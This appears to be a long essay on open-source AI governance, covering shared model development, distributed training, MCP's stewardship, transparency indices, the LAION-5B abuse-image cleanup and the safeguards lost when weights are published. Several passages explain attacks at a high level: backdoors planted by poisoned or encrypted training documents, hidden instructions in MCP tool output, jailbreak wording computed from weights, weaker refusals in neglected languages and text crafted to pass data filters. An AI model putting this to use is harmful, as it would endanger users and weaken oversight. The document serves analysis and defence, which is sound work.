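The contributor only has to store and send B and A, which contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many as W. Engineers call this a rank-16 update because it can combine at most 16 independent patterns of change.

Raffel and his colleagues built *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) to keep track of such patches. It extends Git, the version control program that Torvalds wrote for Linux in 2005. They tested it on a series of changes that a community might make to a model with 3 billion weights. A low-rank update took 0.27 gigabytes to store, compared with 11.4 for a standard tool that saves the whole file again. Fine-tuning that changed all the weights still took more than 10 gigabytes.

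They then trained two copies of the model on different tasks and merged them by averaging the weights, which improved the merged model's score on one of the tasks. Averaging is a crude way to combine contributions, though. If one contributor changes the weights by Δ₁ and another by Δ₂, the average is

W + ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

so the merged model gets each change at half strength, and with ten contributors it would get each at a tenth. Git can keep two programmers' edits to different files in full. Raffel acknowledges that averaging can make a model worse when contributors train on different kinds of data, and suggests building models from separate modules that people can add or replace without disturbing the rest.

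Ai2's FlexOlmo, a research model from 2025, lets an organisation train a module on data it cannot share, starting from a common public model. Others can then add the module to their version or leave it out. This is closer to how Linux drivers work than averaging is, because users can remove one contributor's work and keep everyone else's.

### Why a small patch is hard to review

A Linux maintainer can read a five-line patch and see what it does. The rank-16 update is small compared with the model, but it contains 131,072 unlabelled numbers for one matrix, and a language model has hundreds of matrices. When an input x reaches the matrix, the update adds B(Ax) to the result. In effect, A measures 16 features of the input, which nobody chose or named, and B turns those measurements into changes in the output. The product BA generally changes all 16.8 million of the matrix's weights, so a small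 file can affect any part of the model's behaviour.

Git-Theta can show a maintainer which groups of weights have changed, but not how the changes will affect the model's output. Kandpal and colleagues write that checking every possible output would be intractable, because it could mean running the model on everything people might ask it. In their own experiment, training on one task slightly lowered the model's score on another.

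Maintainers therefore have to rely on sample tests. Suppose a patched model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without giving a harmful reply. The true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day could give 1,000 harmful replies daily. Random questions are even less useful against a deliberate trap like the backdoor in XZ Utils, because the attacker can make the model misbehave only in response to a phrase that no tester would think of.

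Raffel points out that software tests usually check whether a result is correct, while people judge a model by whether its answers are good enough for their purpose. He suggests that maintainers state which tasks they support and promise that a minor update will not make the model significantly worse at them. This would tell contributors what to test but would not protect users who rely on the model for other tasks.

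Neither the proposal nor Git-Theta has changed how major developers work. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote their paper, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 10,000 variants of BERT, an early language model from Google. People had improved it in thousands of ways, but their improvements were not merged back into BERT.

### BLOOM's thousand contributors

BigScience, the largest early attempt at shared decisions, involved people before training began. Hugging Face organised the one-year workshop in 2021, and more than 1,000 researchers joined. Working groups took charge of the data, the model's design, testing, ethics and law. The participants first chose a list of major languages, then agreed that any three people fluent in another language could add it if they also selected its sources and advised on how to process them. The resulting model, BLOOM, covered 46 languages.

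French public research bodies granted computing time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris, and the size of this grant limited how large the model could be. The participants ran small experiments to decide how to use the grant and settled on a model with 176 billion weights. A small engineering team trained this model, BLOOM, for almost four months in 2022, while anyone could follow its progress online. The group released BLOOM that July under a licence that banned certain uses.

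BigScience shared more of the important decisions than any company had, and speakers of a language could influence what the model learned about it. But BLOOM scored well below the best closed models in tests at Stanford later that year. The workshop was also temporary, and most of BLOOM's contributors returned to their ordinary jobs after about a year, whereas Linux has had maintainers since 1991. Participants later released a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, but BigScience never trained a successor.

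### Marin, Olmo and Apertus

Marin has lasted longer, partly because it has employees. David Hall and Percy Liang started it in 2024 as an "open lab". Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, say it aims to share the entire scientific process behind a model, including experiments and training logs. When the 32-billion-parameter model's error rate began to jump, outsiders could see this and offer advice. According to Marin's retrospective, some told the team the run was doomed, some were less sure, and others thought the jumps looked acceptable.

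This process is public, like Linux's, but has no rules for turning comments into decisions. That summer, one engineer kept the training going, mostly while working on other things, and had to decide whose advice to take. Several attempted repairs failed before the change of architecture worked. According to Google, the finished model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests and tied overall with Olmo 3 32B, which was made by a larger team at Ai2. So a very small group can make a competitive model of that size in public, at least with free access to Google's chips.

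Marin needed a proper organisation for its next step, so in 2025 it joined Open Athena, a non-profit, and grew from one full-time employee to ten. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), Hall credits individuals for Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion weights. Larry Dial led the design and training method, and Will Held found most of the data, chose the mixture and built the tests. Hall missed the preparations while on holiday and then ill. He wanted readers to know who had done what, since companies usually credit a new model to the whole organisation or to hundreds of authors. Linux's sign-off lines serve a similar purpose.

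The computing power was a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The gift influenced the design. According to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), the team had 768 chips from July and wanted the best possible model by December. Each week it asked whether another week of tuning would help more than starting at once. It also preferred an architecture close to its earlier ones, because two earlier runs had gone smoothly and a failed run would have used up most of the available time. Ten employees made these choices in public, but neither a vote nor a mailing list could have removed the limits on chips and time.

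The team also published a forecast of the model's performance before training it. Dial reports that the two earlier models had finished within 1% of their forecasts. The main training run for the new model ended on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks before the date the team had announced. Public forecasts help outsiders judge whether developers understand their own methods, a test that a company can avoid by announcing only its successes.

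But Marin still lags behind other developers. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball, a smaller Marin model, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). One reason for Marin's lag, Feuer explains, is that very little good data for the later stages of training is public. Other new laboratories buy it privately. Marin also depends on other developers for its main training text. It started with 152 open datasets, but most of the text came from a handful of laboratories (Held). If a few of them stopped publishing, many supposedly independent projects would be affected.

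Public development does not guarantee that anyone does the safety work. According to its documentation, reproduced in FriendliAI's *marin 32b base*, the 32-billion-parameter model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation". It was a base model for researchers and developers to build on, so releasing it with this warning was not necessarily negligent. But anyone who downloads it has to do that work or find someone who has.

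Ai2 and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus made the main decisions themselves, but the Swiss developers tried to consider people outside the project. They removed text from websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect it, including text that others had gathered before the owners objected. They also wrote a charter of principles for answering controversial questions and surveyed Swiss residents about it. Such consultation can improve a model, but the residents could not amend the charter or replace the people who wrote it.

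### Linux and current models compared

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare Linux with several models on who makes decisions, who maintains them and who pays:

| | Linux | Olmo | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Community and Linux Foundation | Ai2 holds public calls, publishes its plans and accepts contributions | Company decides on releases | Meta decides, with no public forum |
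| Maintenance | Active, by a broad community | Active, by Ai2 | Occasional new versions | Irregular, at Meta's choice |
| Funding | Service companies and donations | Philanthropy | A hedge fund | Meta's own strategy |

Classifying Ai2's Olmo models as community-governed seems generous. A contributor whose work Ai2 rejects can copy the code, data and weights, but would need millions of dollars to train a rival to the next version. Linus Torvalds also has the final say over Linux, but a developer who disagrees with him can build the whole system on a home computer. The right to fork therefore gives Ai2's critics much less bargaining power than it gives Linux developers.

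The difference in maintenance is even larger. Red Hat or a group of volunteers can keep repairing an old version of Linux after Torvalds has moved on. Tan and colleagues cite a report from April 2026 that Meta was turning to closed models and that Llama 4 would be the last of its family. If so, no outside group can take over its development. Tan and colleagues also point out that users' questions and their reactions to the answers are valuable for improving a model. A closed developer collects this data in one place, while an open model's users are spread across many companies that seldom share it. Linux partly makes up for this with public bug reports.

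Collective projects have done better with smaller, specialised models. LAION, a volunteer-led non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that match pictures or sounds with written descriptions. Its sound model had about 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and over 80 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Tan and colleagues say that LAION's models and other community models matched or beat similar closed models when they were released. Scale seems to be a bigger obstacle for collective projects than collaboration itself.

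Tan and colleagues conclude that governments and public institutions should pay for computers, maintenance and free access to models, as they do for roads and libraries. But European governments have funded separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and other languages, which served those languages but left no single project with enough computing power to compete with the best. A new Linux distribution doesn't reduce the resources available to others, because copying software costs almost nothing, whereas each separate model uses chips that another could have used. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is an attempt to pool resources. It has secured more than 10 million chip-hours, but Tan and colleagues describe its models so far as unremarkable compared with the leading open-weight families.

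They also consider the objection that public projects are slow and that special interests can capture them, and respond by citing successes such as GPS and the internet. The internet is an awkward example, because its sponsors paid for research and for a network that many organisations then ran separately. A national model still needs one team to choose its data and train it. Public funding may change whom that team answers to, but it doesn't enable thousands of people to edit the model.

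### Training one model in many places

A community might avoid relying on a single donor if it could pool its own computers. In 2021 about 40 volunteers did this to train sahajBERT, a small Bengali language model. Larger models are harder because the chips normally exchange information after every step, which takes the very fast connections inside a data centre. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that needs far fewer exchanges:

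1. Every site downloads the same weights, θ, and takes its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. Site i subtracts the weights it started with from its new weights, θᵢ, and sends the difference to the group.
4. The group averages the differences from all k sites and applies the result to the shared weights: θ_new = θ + η × (1/k) × Σ(θᵢ − θ), where η sets the size of the change. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous change, which makes training faster and steadier.
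5. Every site downloads the new weights and begins again.

Sites that train a model together spend less time waiting if they exchange weights less often. A model with 10 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 160 seconds. If a training step lasts ten seconds and the sites exchange weights after each one, they spend about 94% of their time waiting. If they exchange weights every 500 steps, waiting adds about 3% to the training time.

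In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo and computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. In March 2026 the group Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It was then the largest model trained this way over the internet. Its developers reported results similar to those of the largest Llama 2 model, from 2023.

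By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per weight per token. Covenant-72B therefore took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Marin's 535-billion model uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, but it trained on 18 trillion tokens, so it took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly five times as many. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. Training over the internet has grown quickly from a small base, but it would have to grow much further to match the training runs that use the most computing.

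Using hardware from many contributors also doesn't necessarily give them a say in decisions. Prime Intellect chose INTELLECT-1's design and data, and its contributors mostly supplied chips. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without permission, but its organisers had written the code and selected the text. To guard against useless or harmful updates from strangers, the system tested whether updates reduced the model's error on sample text. This quick automatic check catches contributors who haven't done the work, but it would probably miss a backdoor that doesn't affect how the model handles ordinary text.

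### Rules that need one responsible developer

Governments that want a model tested, accidents reported or a dangerous training run stopped usually address the model's developer. They could still do this for a project like INTELLECT-1, because Prime Intellect organised it and could have halted it. It would be much harder if anonymous participants kept running a program whose original programmers had left. An order to one participant would stop only that participant's computers, and the rest could carry on. In DiLoCo, every site also has a full copy of the weights, so any participant could publish the model or continue training it alone.

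A threshold based on computing power would not settle who is responsible. If twenty sites shared a run of 10²⁵ operations equally, each would perform only 5 × 10²³. The law could apply to the total, but it would have to require someone to add it up. Regulators could make the organisers responsible, or whoever publishes the finished model, or companies that later offer it to the public. Those companies are the easiest to find, but they get involved only after training, when participants may already have passed on copies. Regulators could also require large suppliers of computing power to identify their customers, though this would miss people who use their own chips.

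No known run of this kind has come close to the frontier without an identifiable organiser, so the problem is mostly a future one. It would become urgent if the gap in computing power closed, or if developers learned to make dangerous models with much less computing power. Linux's sign-off rule, which gives investigators a name to start with, is a limited precedent. A project that accepts updates from strangers could require something similar, but a signature on an update to the weights would identify the sender and would not show what the update does.

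### Shared governance around the models

Companies have been more willing to share control of the software and protocols that surround their models. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch, a software library that many developers use to train models, to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) followed a similar path. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a common way for AI models to use outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connection for each pairing of model and tool. Ten models and 100 tools could require 1,000 connections, but with a common protocol they need only 110 programs, one for each model and each tool.

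OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted MCP during 2025. On 9 December Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had newly set up within the Linux Foundation. Large companies that pay for membership have seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. The board decides on budgets and new projects but leaves technical decisions to each project's maintainers.

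Anyone can propose a change to MCP in public. Before the proposal becomes final, a maintainer has to sponsor it, the core maintainers have to discuss it, and someone has to write a working version. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so a company cannot reserve a seat for its staff. These rules resemble the IETF's, but MCP's lead maintainers can also veto decisions, which gives them a power closer to Torvalds's. MCP's creators at Anthropic were the lead maintainers when the protocol moved. The move left these technical arrangements largely unchanged, so it did more to protect MCP's independence than to give more people control over it.

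Public criticism has improved the protocol. Its first version included little about how a tool should check who was connecting to it. A revision in March 2025 added rules for this, but security specialists objected that the rules mixed up providing a tool with logging people in. The June version separated the two. Critics could point to a sentence in the specification, propose a replacement, and test it in a program, which they could not have done with a fault in a model's weights.

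Each company also gains when its competitors follow the same protocol, because a tool that works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini makes all three more useful. The companies gain much less from sharing the data and training methods that make one model better than another. Similarly, the designers of the internet's protocols could agree on how to exchange packets without agreeing on how to run each other's computers.

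MCP's authority is also as limited as the IETF's. Its specification says that a person "SHOULD" be able to refuse a model's request to use a tool, which in internet standards means a strong recommendation, not a requirement, so a company can omit the safeguard and still use the protocol. A tool can also return text containing hidden instructions, and MCP will deliver it correctly, much as the internet's gateways delivered the Morris worm. Whether the model follows those instructions depends largely on its training, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each still control for their own models.

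## What outsiders can check in a released model, 2022–2026

Outsiders with no say in how a company trains its model can still examine whatever the company releases. In an October 2026 survey, Zingg and colleagues sort models by whether the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the "pipeline". The pipeline is everything else people need to understand how the developer made the model, such as the code for selecting data, training and testing.

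| Published parts | Examples in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 |
| Weights | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Weights and data | Zamba2, from the company Zyphra |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA, from Spain |
| Weights, pipeline and all or most of the data | Olmo, Apertus 1.5, Marin, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

They found no notable developer that published its data or pipeline but kept the weights secret.

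### Studying the weights

Published weights give everyone a fixed version of the model to test. Anyone who downloads them can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes, and check that it matches the developer's. They can then repeat a test a year later on the same model. Customers of a closed model can repeat the questions but can't be sure the same model is answering, because the company may have updated it or may be serving a cheaper one than it advertised.

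Researchers can also observe the calculations inside the model. In 2025 a group used this to study why models that refuse a dangerous request in English sometimes answer it in another language. They gave models harmful and harmless requests and recorded the intermediate values that the models computed before answering. If h stands for the list of values at one stage, then

r = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests)

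gives a direction that largely determines whether the model refuses. This direction was much the same across languages. But in languages other than English the harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated along it, so the model more often failed to recognise the harmful ones. This suggests that developers should add safety examples in more languages, which other experiments cited by Zingg and colleagues have found to help. Someone with only a paid account could have documented the failures but not this explanation.

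### Retraining from the published code

The training code lets outsiders rerun part of the developer's work with something changed. The Open Source Initiative describes an experiment in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and then forgot it. They needed the data, intermediate versions of the model, and a way to continue the training.

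In principle, outsiders could also use the code to check whether the developer is telling the truth. Users of open-source software can compile the published source and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program they downloaded. This rarely works for a model, because repeating a training run with the same code and data usually produces different weights. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total, and thousands of chips working together don't always add in the same order. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures calculates (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. Over many training steps, such differences spread through the whole model.

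One remedy is verifiable training, in which the developer records how its computers rounded numbers so that an auditor can round them the same way when repeating the training. By October 2026 researchers had made this work for models with about 1 billion weights, according to Zingg and colleagues, but not for the largest models. The auditor also has to pay for much of the training again, so very few people could afford the check even if the method improved.

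### Searching the data and reading the records

Outsiders who have a model's training data can search it, as researchers did when they looked for paraphrased test questions in Olmo 3's training text. With only the weights, they might have suspected that some test scores were inflated but would have struggled to prove it.

A developer's records of its decisions and spending contain information that outsiders can't get from the released files. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good settings, the final run of the main training, and post-training. An outsider who estimated the cost from the final run alone would have underestimated it by a factor of five. Outsiders could also see the cautious design of Marin's largest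 model by studying its weights, but only the team's public notes from 2026 link that design to the limited time it had with the donated chips.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known discovery in public training data concerned images. In 2022 the non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. The list contained no pictures, as LAION (2023) later stressed, so anyone training a model on it had to download them from the original sites. Stability AI helped fund the list and used it to train Stable Diffusion.

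LAION had tried to filter out illegal material and had published its filters. It also scored links by the estimated likelihood that the picture was pornographic. But 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew abuse images might have got into their datasets. Google built its Imagen image generator on another LAION dataset, and decided against releasing it in 2022 after an audit found pornography and racist slurs, according to Fortune (2023).

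In 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. His team did this without looking at the pictures, using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images collected by child protection organisations. The team reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

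LAION had put the list online, so Thiel could examine it and publish what he found without LAION's permission. Nobody outside the company could have done the same with the data behind a closed image generator, or behind a model with published weights and secret data.

LAION learned of the report from Bloomberg on 19 December 2023, a day before its release. It withdrew the dataset the same day and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months and should have warned it first, as security researchers usually warn software makers. The criticism seems fair, since an earlier private warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner.

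The repair took eight months. LAION obtained about 16 million hashes of known abuse images from British and Canadian child protection organisations, and more from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of the images behind its own links, which it had computed in early 2023 after security researchers warned that attackers could corrupt training data by replacing images on websites. The comparison let LAION remove suspicious links without opening them. It found 2,236, including Thiel's 1,008, and thought most of the others were probably dead.

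LAION called 2,236 an upper limit, but this holds only for images already on the lists. The hashes LAION used match exact copies, so they can miss a resized picture, and no list includes abuse that nobody has reported.

The new version, Re-LAION-5B, also leaves out about 65 million other links that had high pornography scores and suspicious wording. People with old copies can clean them by deleting every link missing from the new list. The extra removals make this safer because nobody comparing the two lists can tell which few of the missing links led to illegal pictures.

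No comparable procedure existed for the models, because a trained model does not contain the pictures as separate entries that somebody can delete. Thiel praised LAION's work and said that developers should now withdraw the "tainted models". One of these was an old version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had described as the most popular model for making explicit images. It stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, when the company Runway removed it, days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of old models. Runway could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

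### Amazon's million reports

Outsiders could not see Amazon's training data either. During 2025, Amazon scanned images from the public web before training its models on them, and reported possible abuse images to NCMEC more than a million times. NCMEC officials could do nothing with the reports because Amazon gave almost no information about where it had found the images. A company spokesperson says in *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, that Amazon did not have those details. Thiel told Bloomberg that companies should be more open about how they gather training data.

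Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 images and reported that only 4,376 were real and the rest were false alarms. It retracted the false reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images. For months, child protection officials had been working from a figure about 250 times too high, and only Amazon could correct it.

Amazon removed the images before training, but LAION's links had been in use for over a year before any outsider searched them thoroughly. Public data let an independent person find the fault, but a developer can prevent more of the harm by checking its own data before using it.

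### Whether open source AI must include the data

Thiel's search is also relevant to a dispute over what developers may call open source. The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a long public consultation. The definition requires developers to release the weights and the code for preparing data and training. They must also describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent model, but they may withhold data they cannot share.

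There are good reasons for this exception. A hospital may be able to train a model on patients' records but not publish them, and the law in some countries lets developers train on copyrighted text they have no right to republish. Mozilla supported the definition, arguing that a stricter rule would exclude a lot of otherwise open work. It acknowledged that some people would disagree and said it was working to make open datasets more common.

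Critics reply that a description of the training data doesn't let people study a model properly. Zingg and colleagues regard the Initiative's data requirement as too loose and reserve the term "open data" for developers who publish all or most of their training data. LAION-5B is a strong example for the critics. LAION had described its sources and published its filters, and a reader would have concluded that it had dealt with illegal images. Thiel found illegal images in the dataset because he could search the list itself.

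The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that includes IBM and Meta, objected to having a single definition of open-source AI. It worried that developers would have less incentive to release advanced models if their releases didn't qualify as open source. But a company whose release doesn't meet the definition can still publish the model's weights, and loses only the open-source label.

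Developers who publish their data also take a legal risk that secretive competitors largely avoid. Zingg and colleagues point out that an author can search a public dataset for her book and use the result as evidence in court, whereas proving that a closed developer used the book is much harder. This risk has led some developers to stop publishing data. Others publish lists of links, but the material behind the links can change or disappear. For example, the owners of some Finnish news collections changed their licence after developers had used the collections.

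In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Smaller projects such as Olmo and Apertus do publish their data and methods. A model's licence is a poor guide to whether its developer has done so. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had licences that the Initiative approves for software. These licences let people use and modify the weights but do not oblige the developer to explain where the weights came from.

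### Whether open-weight developers disclose more

Wan and colleagues published a broader test in the latest edition of their index, from December 2025. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about 13 companies, such as whether the company states how much data it used. They assessed each company's main model as of May 2025 and left out universities and non-profits.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, gave the five companies with open-weight models an average of about 50 points out of 100, and the eight with closed models about 35. The open group scored higher in all three areas: the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release. But IBM, with 95 points, accounts for much of the gap. Without the top company in each group, the averages are about 39 and 30. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the other three open-weight companies,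 DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

What a company sells may matter more than whether it publishes weights. IBM and AI21 Labs mainly serve other businesses, and so does Writer, which scored over 70 with a closed model. Business customers often ask a supplier detailed questions before signing a contract. But 13 companies are too few to separate these explanations reliably.

The scores on particular topics, shown here as percentages of the available points, are more revealing than the totals:

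| Company | Weights | Model information | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75 | 60 | 71 |
| Meta | Open | 75 | 20 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Open | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 60 | 57 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0 | 60 | 71 |
| Google | Closed | 0 | 20 | 43 |

Open-weight developers do well on model information partly because anyone can read a model's size and design from its files. The other two topics require a company to publish information itself. The monitoring questions include whether outsiders have a clear way to report flaws, whether the company promises not to sue researchers who test its model in good faith, and whether it discloses cases of misuse. DeepSeek could answer all of these without controlling downloaded copies. In these areas, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed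 more than most open-weight developers.

Both groups disclosed almost equally little about some things. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the requested information about the make-up and size of their data, and none adequately reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests they used. Only IBM published code that would let others train the model.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 questions and tightened others, so part of the drop comes from a harder test. Some companies did become more secretive. Meta, which ranked first in 2023, published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). The index measures only what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues gave a point for each satisfactory statement but could seldom check whether it was true.

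### What an inspection can miss

Even with all the files, an inspector cannot rule out hidden behaviour. Zingg and colleagues review experiments in which a few documents planted in a large training set created a backdoor. An attacker can disguise these documents, even by encrypting the harmful part so that it looks like nonsense. Tools for detecting backdoors have worked in many tests but often fail when the bad behaviour does not depend on a trigger phrase. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect from the weights. A clean inspection is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, although the proof does not show that today's language models contain such backdoors.

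Finding a backdoor would not settle who was responsible. A developer that gathers text from the web can plausibly say that a stranger planted the documents that caused it. Outsiders also can't repeat the training exactly, so they can't be sure that the published data produced the published weights, and a dishonest developer could leave the incriminating documents out of the release.

Specialised hardware might help with this last problem. In "attested training", the developer trains the model inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware computes a hash of the training code and signs it with a key that the chipmaker has certified, and the code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Users can compare these hashes with the published files, but they have to trust the chipmaker instead of the developer. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning,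 and it would show only where the weights came from, not whether the data contained a trap.

Many safety questions are about the company, and outsiders can't answer them from the weights. The weights contain no record of employees' warnings before release, poor test results, or customers' complaints afterwards. They also don't show how the company runs its own service. Basdevant and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it, which may include hidden instructions, filters and conversation logs. Someone could study Llama 4 thoroughly and still not know what Meta's chatbot does with a user's messages.

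### What full disclosure gives attackers

Zingg and colleagues also consider how an attacker could use each part of a release. Weights are the most useful part, because an attacker can use them to calculate wording that defeats a model's refusals, as researchers did in 2023. The training data shows which languages the developer neglected, and refusals tend to be weaker in those languages. The pipeline includes the developer's data filters, so an attacker who wants to plant harmful text can write it to get past them.

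Defenders can use the same material. The pipeline is mostly ordinary code, which people can review in the way Raymond described. They can spot malicious scripts, which have come with some models on Hugging Face, and see whether the code loads the data in an order meant to corrupt the model. Much of what companies know about protecting closed models came from research on open ones.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that the balance currently favours attackers, mainly because models are hard to repair. Quick fixes are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault, retraining is expensive, and attackers can keep using the old version even after a repair. Anderson's proof assumed immediate repair, which is even less realistic for models than for software. Zingg and colleagues add that better tools could change their assessment.

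Their evidence counts much more heavily against publishing weights than against publishing the rest. An attacker who has the weights can find a neglected language by trying a few dozen, so the training data saves some time but does not enable a new kind of attack. A developer that has released a model's weights therefore adds fairly little danger by also releasing its training data, and doing so lets others make searches like Thiel's. Disclosing the filters is a more serious concern, because it could help someone corrupt the developer's next model.

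A developer worried about misuse could publish its data and code but withhold the weights. Zingg and colleagues found that no notable developer does this. Competitors would benefit from the data, and authors could search it for their work, so the developer would face most of the disadvantages of openness without the popularity that free weights bring.

### Evaluators inside closed companies

Some companies let selected outsiders examine closed models instead. The simplest form of access is free use of the ordinary service. A company can also give evaluators a version without the usual filters, let them study the weights on its own computers, or show them internal documents and let them interview staff. Evaluators can use the documents and interviews to investigate the company's conduct, which nobody can do by downloading weights.

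Flaws are also easier to correct when every customer uses the company's own copy. In 2025, OpenAI gave testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to ChatGPT Agent, a service that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that the testers found two security flaws, which together could have let an attacker take over a session, and that it fixed both within one business day. Every customer got the correction at once. Runway could not correct the old Stable Diffusion this way.

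The public usually learns little about these arrangements. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they hired to assess risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Five gave researchers free credits to use their models. Just two, Amazon and IBM, said whether they gave anyone special access and roughly how many people had it.

Like other outsiders, evaluators who can see the weights cannot rule out a backdoor or easily confirm how the company trained the model. Far fewer people can evaluate a closed model than can download an open one, so Zingg and colleagues expect closed models to get less scrutiny. Unless a law gives evaluators a right of access, the company chooses them, decides how long they have, and may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Thiel, who had signed no such agreement, published his findings about LAION-5B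 at a time that LAION would not have chosen.

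## Control over misuse after release, 2023–2026

OpenAI could correct ChatGPT Agent for every customer within a day because they all used the company's own copy. A company that hosts its own model can also look for people using it to do harm and stop them. It gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights. Since 2023, researchers have studied how much harm publishing the weights adds, and whether developers can build in safeguards that still work after other people download the model.

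### What each control becomes after a download

Suppose a man wants an AI model to help him break into a company's computers. To use a closed model, he has to open an account, and the developer may check his identity before unlocking the model's more sensitive features. A filter scans his requests and the model's answers and blocks any that look like part of an attack. If he words his requests carefully enough to get past the filter, the developer still has a record of them. Over several weeks, its staff may notice a pattern that no single request revealed, close his account, and use what they learned to improve the filter.

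If he downloads an open-weight model, none of this happens unless he sets it up himself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describe the controls that developers lose when they release a model's weights. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the second paper with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

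| Control | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and answers | Filters run on the developer's servers | The user can leave the filters out |
| Refusals learned in training | Some users talk the model out of them | Users can also train them away |
| Monitoring | The developer keeps records and looks for patterns | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks | The developer can limit sensitive features to people it knows | A download site can ask for a name, but anyone can pass on a copy |
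| Account closure | The user loses access | There is no account to close |
| Hidden labels on AI-made content | The developer adds them to every answer or picture | The user can leave them out or remove them |
| Later repair | One change reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can stop its own downloads, but existing copies keep working |

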